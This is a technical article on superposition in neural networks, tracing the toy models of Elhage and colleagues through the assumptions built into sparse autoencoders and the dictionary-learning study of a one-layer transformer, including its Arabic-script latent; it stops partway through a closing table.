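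The main results are easy to reproduce. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated many of them for comments in the original paper. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduces the two-feature case exactly and the large-scale pattern of phases statistically. But the Redwood researchers found the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions, so its exact boundaries are specific to the ReLU.

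### Polygons and polyhedra

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues made 400 features identical in importance and sparsity and gave the network 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the network used almost exactly half a dimension per feature, because it stored the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The researchers had expected the number of stored features to rise smoothly with sparsity.

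To look at single features, they defined the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. In the equilateral triangle, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The measured fractions clustered at a few values, each of which belongs to a geometric shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
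|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other. If every stored feature has length 1 and the bias is zero, feature benefit is constant and only interference is left to minimise, so the directions behave like points that push each other apart. Larger sets split into groups at right angles to each other, so the groups don't interfere. Five features in three dimensions, for example, form a triangle and an opposite pair, which together use 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions.

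These shapes deform gradually when features differ. In a pentagon of features that are each active 5% of the time, the others move towards one feature as it becomes rarer. When it is about 2.5 times as rare as the rest, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network no longer represents the rare feature.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was "too elegant to be true" of networks in general. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) studied nearly the same network, but with separate weights for writing and reading. They considered the case where the number of identical, independent features becomes very large. The interference on each feature is then the sum of many small contributions, so it follows a bell curve, and the loss depends on only three numbers: how strongly the network reads each feature, the bias, and the spread of the interference.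 They confirmed this by building a very regular set of weights by hand that performed as well as the trained ones. For large networks of this kind, the exact arrangement of directions hardly matters as long as the interference is small and evenly spread.

Cowsik and colleagues also found that, for very sparse features, the loss per feature scales roughly as p²n/m, so it shrinks with the square of p, as in the two-feature case. Replacing the ReLU with another function that acts on each reading separately can reduce the loss only by a constant factor.

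### Correlated features

Elhage and colleagues relaxed some of their assumptions in the same paper. To study correlation, they grouped features into sets and used a single random draw to decide whether all the features in a set were zero. An image classifier might have such a set for fur, ears and eyes. They also tried anti-correlated sets, in which at most one feature could be active at a time.

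The network placed correlated features at right angles when it had enough dimensions. When it had to fit three correlated pairs into two dimensions, it placed the two features in each pair side by side. It placed anti-correlated features in opposite directions. As correlated features became active more often, the network merged pairs into single directions. It merged none of the three pairs when the features were active less than about 5% of the time, and all of them above about 25%.

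In a network with 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 correlated features, the features within each set had almost perpendicular directions, and the overlaps were between the sets. If real networks do the same, simpler methods might work on a narrow range of inputs, but Elhage and colleagues did not think this would be enough for safety claims, which have to hold for all inputs.

A later study of correlated data, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), describes a similar change of strategy. With very few dimensions, its ReLU network arranges the features in a circle that follows the main correlations in the data. Much of the interference then reinforces the correct reading, whereas interference between independent features is pure noise. With more dimensions, the network switches to arranging the features in opposite pairs.

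### Computing with overlapping features

The main network only stores features and, like the residual stream, has no neurons. To study polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes the individual hidden units meaningful. At first they kept the task of restoring the input, but the extra ReLU was of no use for this and training found ways around it. They therefore chose a task that needs one, computing the absolute value of every feature:

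h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The feature values now range from −1 to 1, and the target is |x|. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, one for positive and one for negative values. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

The larger version had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features by the obvious method of using two neurons for each. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. When features were always active, every neuron served a single feature. When features were active 3% of the time, a few neurons served many unimportant features, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, the same layer contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and many neurons had one main feature and several weaker ones.

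One trick the network learned is to store two features in a neuron with unequal weights. Suppose the neuron's input weights are 2 for feature 1 and −½ for feature 2, and its output weights are ½ and 2. When feature 2 is −1, the neuron's activity is ½, which correctly adds 1 to feature 2's output and adds only ¼ to feature 1's. When feature 1 is 1, the activity is 2, which correctly adds 1 to feature 1's output but wrongly adds 4 to feature 2's. A second neuron then pushes feature 2's output below zero, and the final ReLU removes the error.

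The experiment shows that a trained network can compute with features in superposition, at least approximately. But the absolute value is a simple function, and the network computes it separately for each feature. Elhage and colleagues left open whether the absolute value is typical of useful computation. Cowsik and colleagues add that longer computations are harder because errors from imperfect readings tend to build up from step to step.

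### The assumptions one by one

Elhage and colleagues name three major assumptions about their data, but their experiments rely on several more. The three named assumptions are that features are sparse, outnumber the neurons, and differ in importance.

| Assumption | Explicit or implicit? | Does the same paper relax it? |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers know the features | Explicit | No |
| Features are sparse | Explicit | Yes, it varies sparsity down to features that are always active |
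| Features outnumber dimensions | Explicit | Only in small test cases |
| Features are independent and equally sparse | Explicit for the main experiments | Yes, with correlated sets and with one feature rarer than the rest |
| Each feature has one direction | Explicit | No, but an appendix discusses alternatives |
| Feature values are never negative | Implicit in the range from 0 to 1 | Yes, in the absolute-value network |
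| The network stores features and does not compute with them | Explicit | Yes, in the absolute-value network |
| The loss is the squared error on each feature, with fixed importances | Explicit, except that importances never depend on context | In part, with both equal and unequal importances |
| There is one bottleneck, with no depth, attention or sequence | Implicit | No |

**Known features.** The experimenters supply the toy model's features, so they don't need a general definition of a feature there. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property people can understand, or any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network. They wrote the paper with the third in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular.

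**Sparsity and number.** The argument for assuming that features are sparse and outnumber neurons is that the world contains many things that rarely come up. Most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, and language models know about so many obscure people that they presumably outnumber the neurons. Together, the two assumptions limit how much a network can store. For n features that are each active with probability p, results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, imply that the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to n·p·log(1/p). So for a fixed p, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width of the layer. The exponential growth that Garg and colleagues allow for does not apply here, because the number of features active at once rises with n. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit on features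 per dimension fivefold.

**One direction per feature.** The equation h = Wx makes this true by construction. An appendix gives a counterexample, in which one number t stores two values x and y between 0 and 1:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z.

The brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, t is 0.362. The first decimal place gives x to within a tenth, and the remaining digits give y. For features that are always active, an approximation that a network could compute beats linear storage even at Z = 3. Elhage and colleagues still doubted that networks often store values this way, because packing and unpacking them takes extra neurons and is probably hard to learn. They presented this as an intuition and asked for experiments.

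**Non-negative values.** The opposite-pair arrangement requires x₁ and x₂ to be non-negative. If they can be negative, a hidden value of 0.5 could mean that x₁ is 0.5 or that x₂ is −0.5, and the ReLU gives the same output in both cases. The uniform distribution matters less, and the paper calls it arbitrary. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's results show that superposition can also be useful when values are symmetric around zero, but with a different activation function.

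The toy network's loss counts the error on every feature separately. A language model's loss depends only on how well it predicts the next token, so it doesn't directly reward preserving a feature. The importance assigned to each feature in the toy model is meant to represent its usefulness in prediction, but it is the same for every input. In a language model, whether a text is in French may matter a lot for predicting one token and not at all for the next.

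The toy network has a single bottleneck, where it writes its features once and reads them immediately afterwards. It has no counterpart to a transformer's attention or to its later layers, which can correct earlier ones. The single ReLU readout is weaker than compressed sensing methods, which search for the sparsest set of features that fits the measurements, so even the storage results depend on the architecture.

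### What the authors expected of real networks

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise, but they thought both superposition and a mixture of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several were likely to occur in real networks. They were less sure about a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause large errors. In the toy model, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. They were most doubtful about the geometric shapes and about the sudden jumps they had seen during training.

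*Toy Models of Superposition* supports the realism of its model mainly by showing that it matches what researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons. Real networks have such neurons, often in the same layer as neurons with a clear meaning. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they become more common in later layers. This fits the toy model if later layers represent rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, which also fits if they distinguish rare meanings of a token, such as "die" in English and in German.

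These matches only weakly support the model. The observations came before it, and the explanations rely on certain features being rare, without measurements of how rare they are. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Elhage and colleagues' open questions included how realistic the toy models are, how to tell, and whether researchers could estimate the sparsity and importance of features in real networks.

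"Toy Models of Superposition" also predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. These models run only some blocks of neurons for each token, so they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

### Three strategies for resolving superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to list all of a network's features. With a complete list, researchers might be able to rule out that a model contains mechanisms for some harmful behaviour, including behaviour nobody had thought to test for. "Toy Models of Superposition" defines a solution to superposition as any method that produces such a list, and describes three approaches to finding one.

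The first is to train models that have no superposition. In the toy model, adding a penalty on the size of the hidden activations is enough to remove superposition, but it raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected a large increase in loss for a language model with a fixed number of neurons, but possibly a smaller one for architectures such as mixture-of-experts. Bricken and colleagues later reported that their attempts at this strategy had failed. Even a weak model without superposition would have been useful for research, because its features would be known and could serve as a reference for studying ordinary models.

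A hybrid approach would reduce superposition during training and untangle the rest afterwards. If training has reached the amount of superposition with the lowest loss, reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss.

The remaining strategy is to search the unmodified model's activation vectors for the feature directions. This cannot harm the model's performance, but researchers do not know how many features to look for, and nothing in the model's training has made the features easier to separate. Elhage and colleagues also expected the computation to be enormous, since it would involve activations from millions of neurons over billions of tokens and perhaps a thousand times as many directions as neurons.

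The first test of this strategy after the paper's publication again used synthetic data. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, created known features, combined them sparsely and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. They reported, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues added to the online version of the paper, that the autoencoder recovered directions almost identical to the true ones. Their results on activations from a small language model were inconclusive, and they suspected that their autoencoders were too small or had not trained long enough.

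## How the sparse autoencoder takes over the toy model's assumptions

An SAE has nearly the same layers as the toy network, in the opposite order. The toy network goes from feature values to an activation vector and back, while the SAE goes from an activation vector to latents and back. The assumptions Elhage and colleagues made about their data therefore became the design of the SAEs that later researchers used on language models.

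### The same layers in reverse

Let a be an activation vector, f the list of latent values and D the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions. E is the encoder's weight matrix, and b and c are lists of constants. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the SAE compares with the toy network as follows:

| | Toy network | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Feature values x | Activation vector a |
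| First step | h = Wx | f = ReLU(E(a − c) + b) |
| Second step | x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) | a′ = Df + c |
| Training compares | x′ with x | a′ with a |

The SAE's encoder has the same form as the toy network's output layer, and its decoder has the same form as the first layer. If E were Wᵀ and c were zero, the latents computed from h would equal the toy network's output x′.

The toy model is trained to reconstruct the feature values x, but nobody has x for a language model. SAE training instead compares each activation vector with its reconstruction, which is not enough to determine a set of directions. In the earlier example with six latents, the three axes and their opposites rebuild every vector perfectly if there is no threshold, whatever features produced it. Bricken and colleagues therefore took a further criterion from the toy model and looked for a decomposition with few active latents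 and more directions than neurons.

### The loss as a search for the most probable causes

Leaving out the constant c, the loss for one activation vector is

L = ‖a − Df‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values. The ReLU makes the latents non-negative, so here the penalty is just their sum. The researcher chooses λ. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could halve every latent and double its direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

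*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows which assumptions about the data this loss implies. It builds on 1990s work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who used sparse coding to model the visual cortex.

Suppose the activation vector is a sum of fixed directions plus random noise, a = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + noise, and the noise in each dimension follows a normal distribution with variance σ². The probability of observing a, given the causes f, is then proportional to exp(−‖a − Df‖²/2σ²).

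Suppose also that the causes are independent and never negative, and that small values are more likely than large ones. If each follows an exponential distribution with rate β, the probability of the whole list f is proportional to exp(−β Σᵢ fᵢ).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the causes given the activation vector is proportional to the product of the two expressions. The most probable list of causes is the one that minimises the negative logarithm of this product,

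‖a − Df‖²/2σ² + β Σᵢ fᵢ.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss, with λ = 2σ²β. Each part of an SAE thus carries an assumption from the toy model:

| Part of the SAE | Toy assumption |
|---|---|
| Squared error of a sum of fixed directions | Each feature has one direction, and contributions add up |
| L1 penalty | Features are sparse |
| One λ for all latents, with the penalties added up | Features are independent and equally sparse |
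| ReLU in the encoder | Feature values are never negative |
| More latents than dimensions | Features outnumber dimensions |
| Loss added up over tokens, one at a time | The data have no sequence |

The sparse autoencoder changes the toy model's sparsity assumption slightly. A toy feature is exactly zero most of the time, while the autoencoder assumes an exponential distribution, whose values are never exactly zero. The toy distribution would lead to the same penalty for every active latent, however strongly it activates. Such a penalty makes training by gradient descent hard, though the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope use one.

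The assumption in the last row of the table conflicts most plainly with language. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation vector. The vectors also occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, while the loss implies the same expected number of active latents at every position.

For image models, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches of an image leaves the SAE loss unchanged. They added a term to the loss that rewards agreement between neighbouring patches, and recovery of known features improved in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. However, they generated the synthetic data with the spatial structure that the new term assumes.

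A wrong prior has little effect when only one set of causes could plausibly have produced an activation vector. It can lead to wrong answers when several sets fit about equally well, which is more likely when many directions overlap.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty distorts the latents even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1 and the SAE has learned its direction exactly. The loss is then

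(1 − f)² + λf.

For a feature of strength 1, the slope of the loss is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best value for the latent is 0.9, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength by 10%. In general, a feature of strength v shrinks to v − λ/2, or to zero if v is smaller than λ/2. At the same λ, a strength of 5 becomes 4.9, a strength of 0.3 becomes 0.2, and any strength up to 0.1 becomes zero.

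In the probabilistic reading, shrinkage occurs because an exponential distribution makes a slightly smaller cause more likely than a slightly larger one, so the most probable value is always lower than the activation vector alone would suggest. In the toy data, every strength between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so shrinkage comes from replacing this uniform distribution with an exponential one. Later designs such as TopK avoid shrinkage by limiting how many latents are active instead of penalising their strength.

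### The first test with known features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described their synthetic test in December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as features. They made each synthetic activation vector by adding up about five features on average, each with a random strength. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together, so the data already departed from the toy model's assumptions of equal sparsity and independence.

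They measured recovery by finding each true direction's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones), then averaging these maxima. Recovery was almost complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the size of the true one, as long as λ was within a range that spanned about a factor of ten. Even on this toy data, an SAE trained with too low a λ could reconstruct the data well but recover the features poorly.

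Conjecture also looked for signs of recovery that can be measured without knowing the true features. In the synthetic data, dead latents appeared once the dictionary was too large or the sparsity penalty too strong. The loss barely changed over the range of penalty coefficients λ that gave good recovery. Two dictionaries of different sizes learned similar features if both were large enough to hold all the features.

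On activations from a small six-layer transformer, all three signs looked different. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, the loss showed no clear optimum, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. The possible reasons they listed included SAEs that were too small or undertrained, real features that are spread over a range of directions, irreducible noise, and far more superposition than two features per dimension.

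The synthetic test answered the open question of whether an SAE would find the true directions or other directions that also reconstruct well. It found the true ones, which mildly surprised the researchers. The result supports the claim that if activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, a simple SAE can find those directions. It is not evidence that real activation vectors have this structure, because the researchers built the synthetic data to have it.

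Later tests weakened the conditional claim as well. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned their feature directions in training, whereas Conjecture drew its directions at random. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that SAEs trained on the activations of small trained networks learned combinations of features instead of the true features, whatever the learning rate or penalty. This largely persisted even when 75% of the examples contained only one feature.

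The penalty is one possible reason. If two perpendicular features are both active at strength 1, representing them with two separate latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the recovery problem harder by putting 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other designs almost none.

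In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added correlations and hierarchies between features, such as a "dog" feature that can be active only when "animal" is. They put 16,384 features into 768 dimensions and measured how well each latent detects its closest feature using the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. The best SAE reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activation vectors contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

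### When recovery is guaranteed

Mathematicians have long studied when a sparse dictionary can be recovered from data, and *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies one of their theorems to SAEs. The theorem depends on the spark condition, which requires that any two different lists of feature values with at most k nonzero entries each produce different activation vectors.

The triangle from the first section meets this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 produce the vector (0.5, 0.87), and so does feature 3 at strength −1. If values cannot be negative, every vector in the plane has only one explanation with at most two active features. The non-negativity assumption can therefore determine whether a problem has a unique solution.

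Suppose the condition holds for both the true and the learned dictionary, at most k features are active at a time, and the SAE reconstructs the data perfectly with at most k latents. With suitable data, the learned dictionary must then equal the true one, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The theorem gives a set of k·C(d, k)² examples that is enough to guarantee this, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. Song and colleagues' experiment has 16 features in 8 dimensions with three active at a time, so the set contains 940,800 examples. For 4,096 features with 20 active at a time, it contains about 10¹⁰⁹.

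Recovery can work with far less data. With 50,000 examples, a TopK SAE reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE. The theorem does not cover the standard SAE because shrinkage prevents perfect reconstruction.

The theorem describes a perfect solution but doesn't show that training finds it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents the first SAE training algorithm with a proof of recovery. The algorithm adjusts the latents' constants to control how often each latent activates, and provably finds all the features if the data come from the paper's statistical model. Both results depend on assumptions about how the data were generated, and no proof of this kind can establish that a language model meets them.

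### Too weak or suitably weak

An SAE's encoder estimates the causes of each activation vector with one matrix multiplication and one ReLU, instead of searching for the most probable causes. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder cannot recover all sparse causes, even when a search could.

In the triangle, when features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the one-step reading gives 0.5 for each, although 1 and 1 are the only non-negative strengths that produce this vector with at most two active features. Different weights cannot solve this in general, because a ReLU unit is active only on one side of a straight line. Feature 1 contributes to every vector in two of the three sectors between the directions, and no straight line separates those two sectors from the third.

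Bricken and colleagues chose the weak encoder because they worried that a search might be "too strong" and find features in the activation vectors that the language model cannot access. Like the encoder, a model's MLP layer applies one matrix multiplication and a nonlinear function to the activations, so an encoder of similar power should find roughly the features the model can use.

O'Neill and colleagues call this restriction "overly restrictive", because many rounds of attention and MLP layers produce a language model's activations. In their small synthetic experiments, a search for the sparsest causes recovered both the causes and the dictionary better than an SAE did. On GPT-2, they added a hidden layer to one SAE's encoder and had a language model write explanations of 500 latents. The explanations predicted the latents' activity with a median F1 score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for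 the standard SAE. These latents are therefore easier to describe, but later layers may still not use the properties they represent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a different disadvantage of stronger encoders. One of their SAEs selected its latents one at a time and subtracted each latent's contribution before selecting the next. It reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. As they increased superposition, its reconstruction improved while its feature recovery got worse. The encoder was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data with the wrong dictionary.

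These results are compatible because the experiments used different settings. O'Neill and colleagues used mostly small sets of independent features and as many latents as features, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used correlated features and only a quarter as many latents as features. The second setting is probably closer to a language model, which favours the simple encoder. But a simple encoder is suitable only if the language model reads its features in a similarly simple way, as the toy network does by construction.

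### Each encoder presupposes a geometry

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) generalises the point about straight lines. For each SAE design, it works out the region of activation space in which a latent can be active. The latent can detect one concept and nothing else only if that concept fills a region of the same shape.

With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a latent is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. With TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the values of the other latents, so the regions where latents are active are more flexible and depend mainly on angle. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, so it suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

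Hindupur and colleagues tested the first prediction on two-dimensional clusters of points, each representing a concept. A straight line could easily separate a cluster far from the origin from the rest, but clusters near the origin had others around them. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents achieved a perfect F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster, but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one.

To test the second prediction, they created five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The six-dimensional cluster required k = 8.

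They also built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation vector's distance from a learned point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first experiment. On a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while the ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower.

SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts, and its success depends on the choice of test cases. Hindupur and colleagues studied concepts that exclude each other, such as noun and verb, whereas the toy model's features add up within one activation vector. The experiments show that an SAE's design limits what it can find, but they do not establish which design fits most of what a language model represents.

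*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that what counts as recovering a concept depends on how the SAE represents concepts. Ordinary SAEs treat them as directions. If they are treated as points instead, a reconstruction has to lie between those points, and a different dictionary counts as correct.

### Testing an assumption with a tool that contains it

The SAE method therefore has the toy model's assumptions of sparse sums of fixed directions, non-negative values and independence built into it, and every SAE description of a language model will reflect them. An SAE description of a layer as a sparse sum of directions is thus no evidence that the layer works that way.

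How well an SAE fits does not settle whether the linear assumption is true. Korznikov and colleagues obtained good reconstructions with mostly wrong directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso obtained imperfect recovery from data that met the assumption exactly.

A better test compares how SAEs behave on synthetic data and on a language model. Conjecture's three signs amounted to such a comparison, and the first result did not support using the synthetic data as a model of the real data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built richer synthetic data that reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including the gap between SAEs and trained classifiers. They also suggest building synthetic data on rival hypotheses to see which matches language models best. Until someone does, the resemblance shows only that their assumptions fit the evidence, and other assumptions may fit it too.

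Bricken and colleagues offer the strongest reply to the charge of circularity. The SAE loss does not measure how a direction affects the language model's output, so researchers can use these effects as an independent check. For example, training on reconstruction does not guarantee that increasing a latent that is active on Arabic text will make the model more likely to produce Arabic.

Such a result is evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that it is one of the model's own units, because a mixture of several directions related to Arabic could have the same effect. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones in which they fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to such values. On a test of targeted edits to a language model's behaviour, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones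 0.72.

The "partly random" directions can still change considerably during training. In one version, each could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that starting point. Even so, if fixing or restricting the directions barely changes the editing score, we cannot conclude from a good score that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

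## Dictionary learning on a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest language model they felt they did not understand, a transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and one attention layer followed by one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text dataset, and trained a second copy from a different random starting point for comparison.

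They then ran the model on 40 million pieces of text and collected the MLP layer's activation vectors for 250 tokens from each. They trained each SAE on about 8 billion of these vectors. The smallest SAE had 512 latents, the same as the number of neurons in the layer, and the largest had 131,072. Most of the analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents.

A small model had practical advantages. It presumably has fewer features than a large one, so a dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover them. The team could also train the model for a very long time, which they hoped would give cleaner representations. The effects of its latents on the output are almost linear, which makes them easy to calculate.

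### Why removing superposition did not remove polysemantic neurons

The team had initially tried to train language models without superposition, the first of the three strategies in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They pushed the models towards sparse activity, in the extreme case until only one neuron fired at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

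Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Training minimises the squared error on each feature in the toy networks, but the cross-entropy loss in a language model. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

In the first section's example, a model has a single on/off neuron to represent four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different token. Cross-entropy loss is lower when the neuron fires for both A and B than when it fires only for A, even though nothing is in superposition.

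The result is different with squared error, measured between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others. If the neuron fires only for A, the model's error is 0 when A is present. The other three quarters of the time, it splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, with an error of (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3, so the average error is 1/2. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, with an error of (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. The two solutions therefore have the same average error, and if errors on A's token count double, the neuron with one meaning gives the lower error.

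| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Squared error with A counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The difference arises because a neuron reduces cross-entropy loss by narrowing down the next token, and an on/off neuron does this best when it fires half the time. In this example, the neuron could represent a single feature if that feature were present in half of all inputs. Most features of language are presumably much rarer, and a neuron reserved for one of them would almost always be inactive and give the model very little information.

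Experiments on toy tasks had looked more promising. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that networks with sparse inputs could have more single-meaning neurons without performing worse, and that starting training with negative biases was enough to find such a solution. But according to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that solutions with more and fewer single-meaning neurons performed equally well only because of the particular task.

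In the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Chris Olah describe two neurons from the sparse language models. One neuron fired on three kinds of input, including the "'s" in "it's" and the "of" in "many of". No other neuron distinguished these inputs, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because its output also depends on the rest of the residual stream, which contained the information needed to tell them apart.

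Chen and Olah then trained a model whose output depended only on the MLP layer. Its performance was poor, and it still had a polysemantic neuron, which fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". After weak firing the model predicted words such as "was", and after strong firing it predicted "acy". A neuron can encode meaning in its strength because the output layer turns several scores into probabilities and favours the highest. Suppose a neuron's activity x is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the scores for the three corresponding tokens are x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8:

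| Activity x | Score for A's token | Score for B's token | Score for C's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | **7** |

The correct token always has the highest score. This code contradicts the assumption that each feature has its own direction, because three features share one. Chen and Olah's two neurons show that penalising activity can replace superposition with something harder to interpret. Both come from heavily constrained models, so they are not evidence that ordinary language models often use such codes.

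*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another way neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. A layer may have fewer features than neurons, with feature directions that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. The author still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models.

### Judging an SAE without known features

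Bricken and colleagues did not know their language model's features, so they could not check whether an SAE had recovered the right directions. They instead required that people be able to describe when a latent is active, that its effect on the output fit this description, and that the latents together account for much of what the layer does. A dictionary could meet all three requirements without matching the units that the model uses.

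*Towards Monosemanticity* found no satisfactory single measure of success. The main candidate was the total information needed to describe the latents and the reconstruction error. However, SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token sometimes scored better on this measure than sparser ones, and it did not generally agree with people's judgement of how interpretable the latents were. The team instead relied on inspection by eye, reconstruction error, and counts of how many latents were in use and how often each fired.

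They had already run into the same difficulty in small networks that classify handwritten digits, as Jermyn and colleagues report in the same issue of Anthropic's updates. The latents looked interpretable, with several for different ways of drawing each digit, and they affected the output accordingly. But they could have been just clusters of similar images. The researchers had hoped to identify the true number of features by finding a dictionary size beyond which the reconstruction error fell much more slowly, but they found no such size.

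### A latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues studied a few latents in detail, choosing ones whose meaning a program could check. One responds to Arabic script, which a program can easily recognise because its characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters.

Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its value is above 5. The latent misses some Arabic text, including several occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different Arabic latent fires. The correlation between the latent's activity and an automatic score for Arabic script was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

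To test whether the model uses this direction, the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation vectors and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and its predictions improved only for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. In the opposite experiment, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the latent at its highest observed value, and the model continued with text that fitted the latent's description. Both results are evidence, independent of the SAE's training, that the direction affects the model's predictions.

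The latent did not correspond to any single neuron. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Neel Nanda found the same pattern when he replicated the study on another one-layer model. Only 4% of his latents had directions that a single neuron accounted for well, and 92% had directions spread over more than ten neurons.

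In the second transformer, an SAE found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent. The other latents studied in detail had similar counterparts:

| Latent | Correlation with the automatic score | Correlation with the closest latent in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
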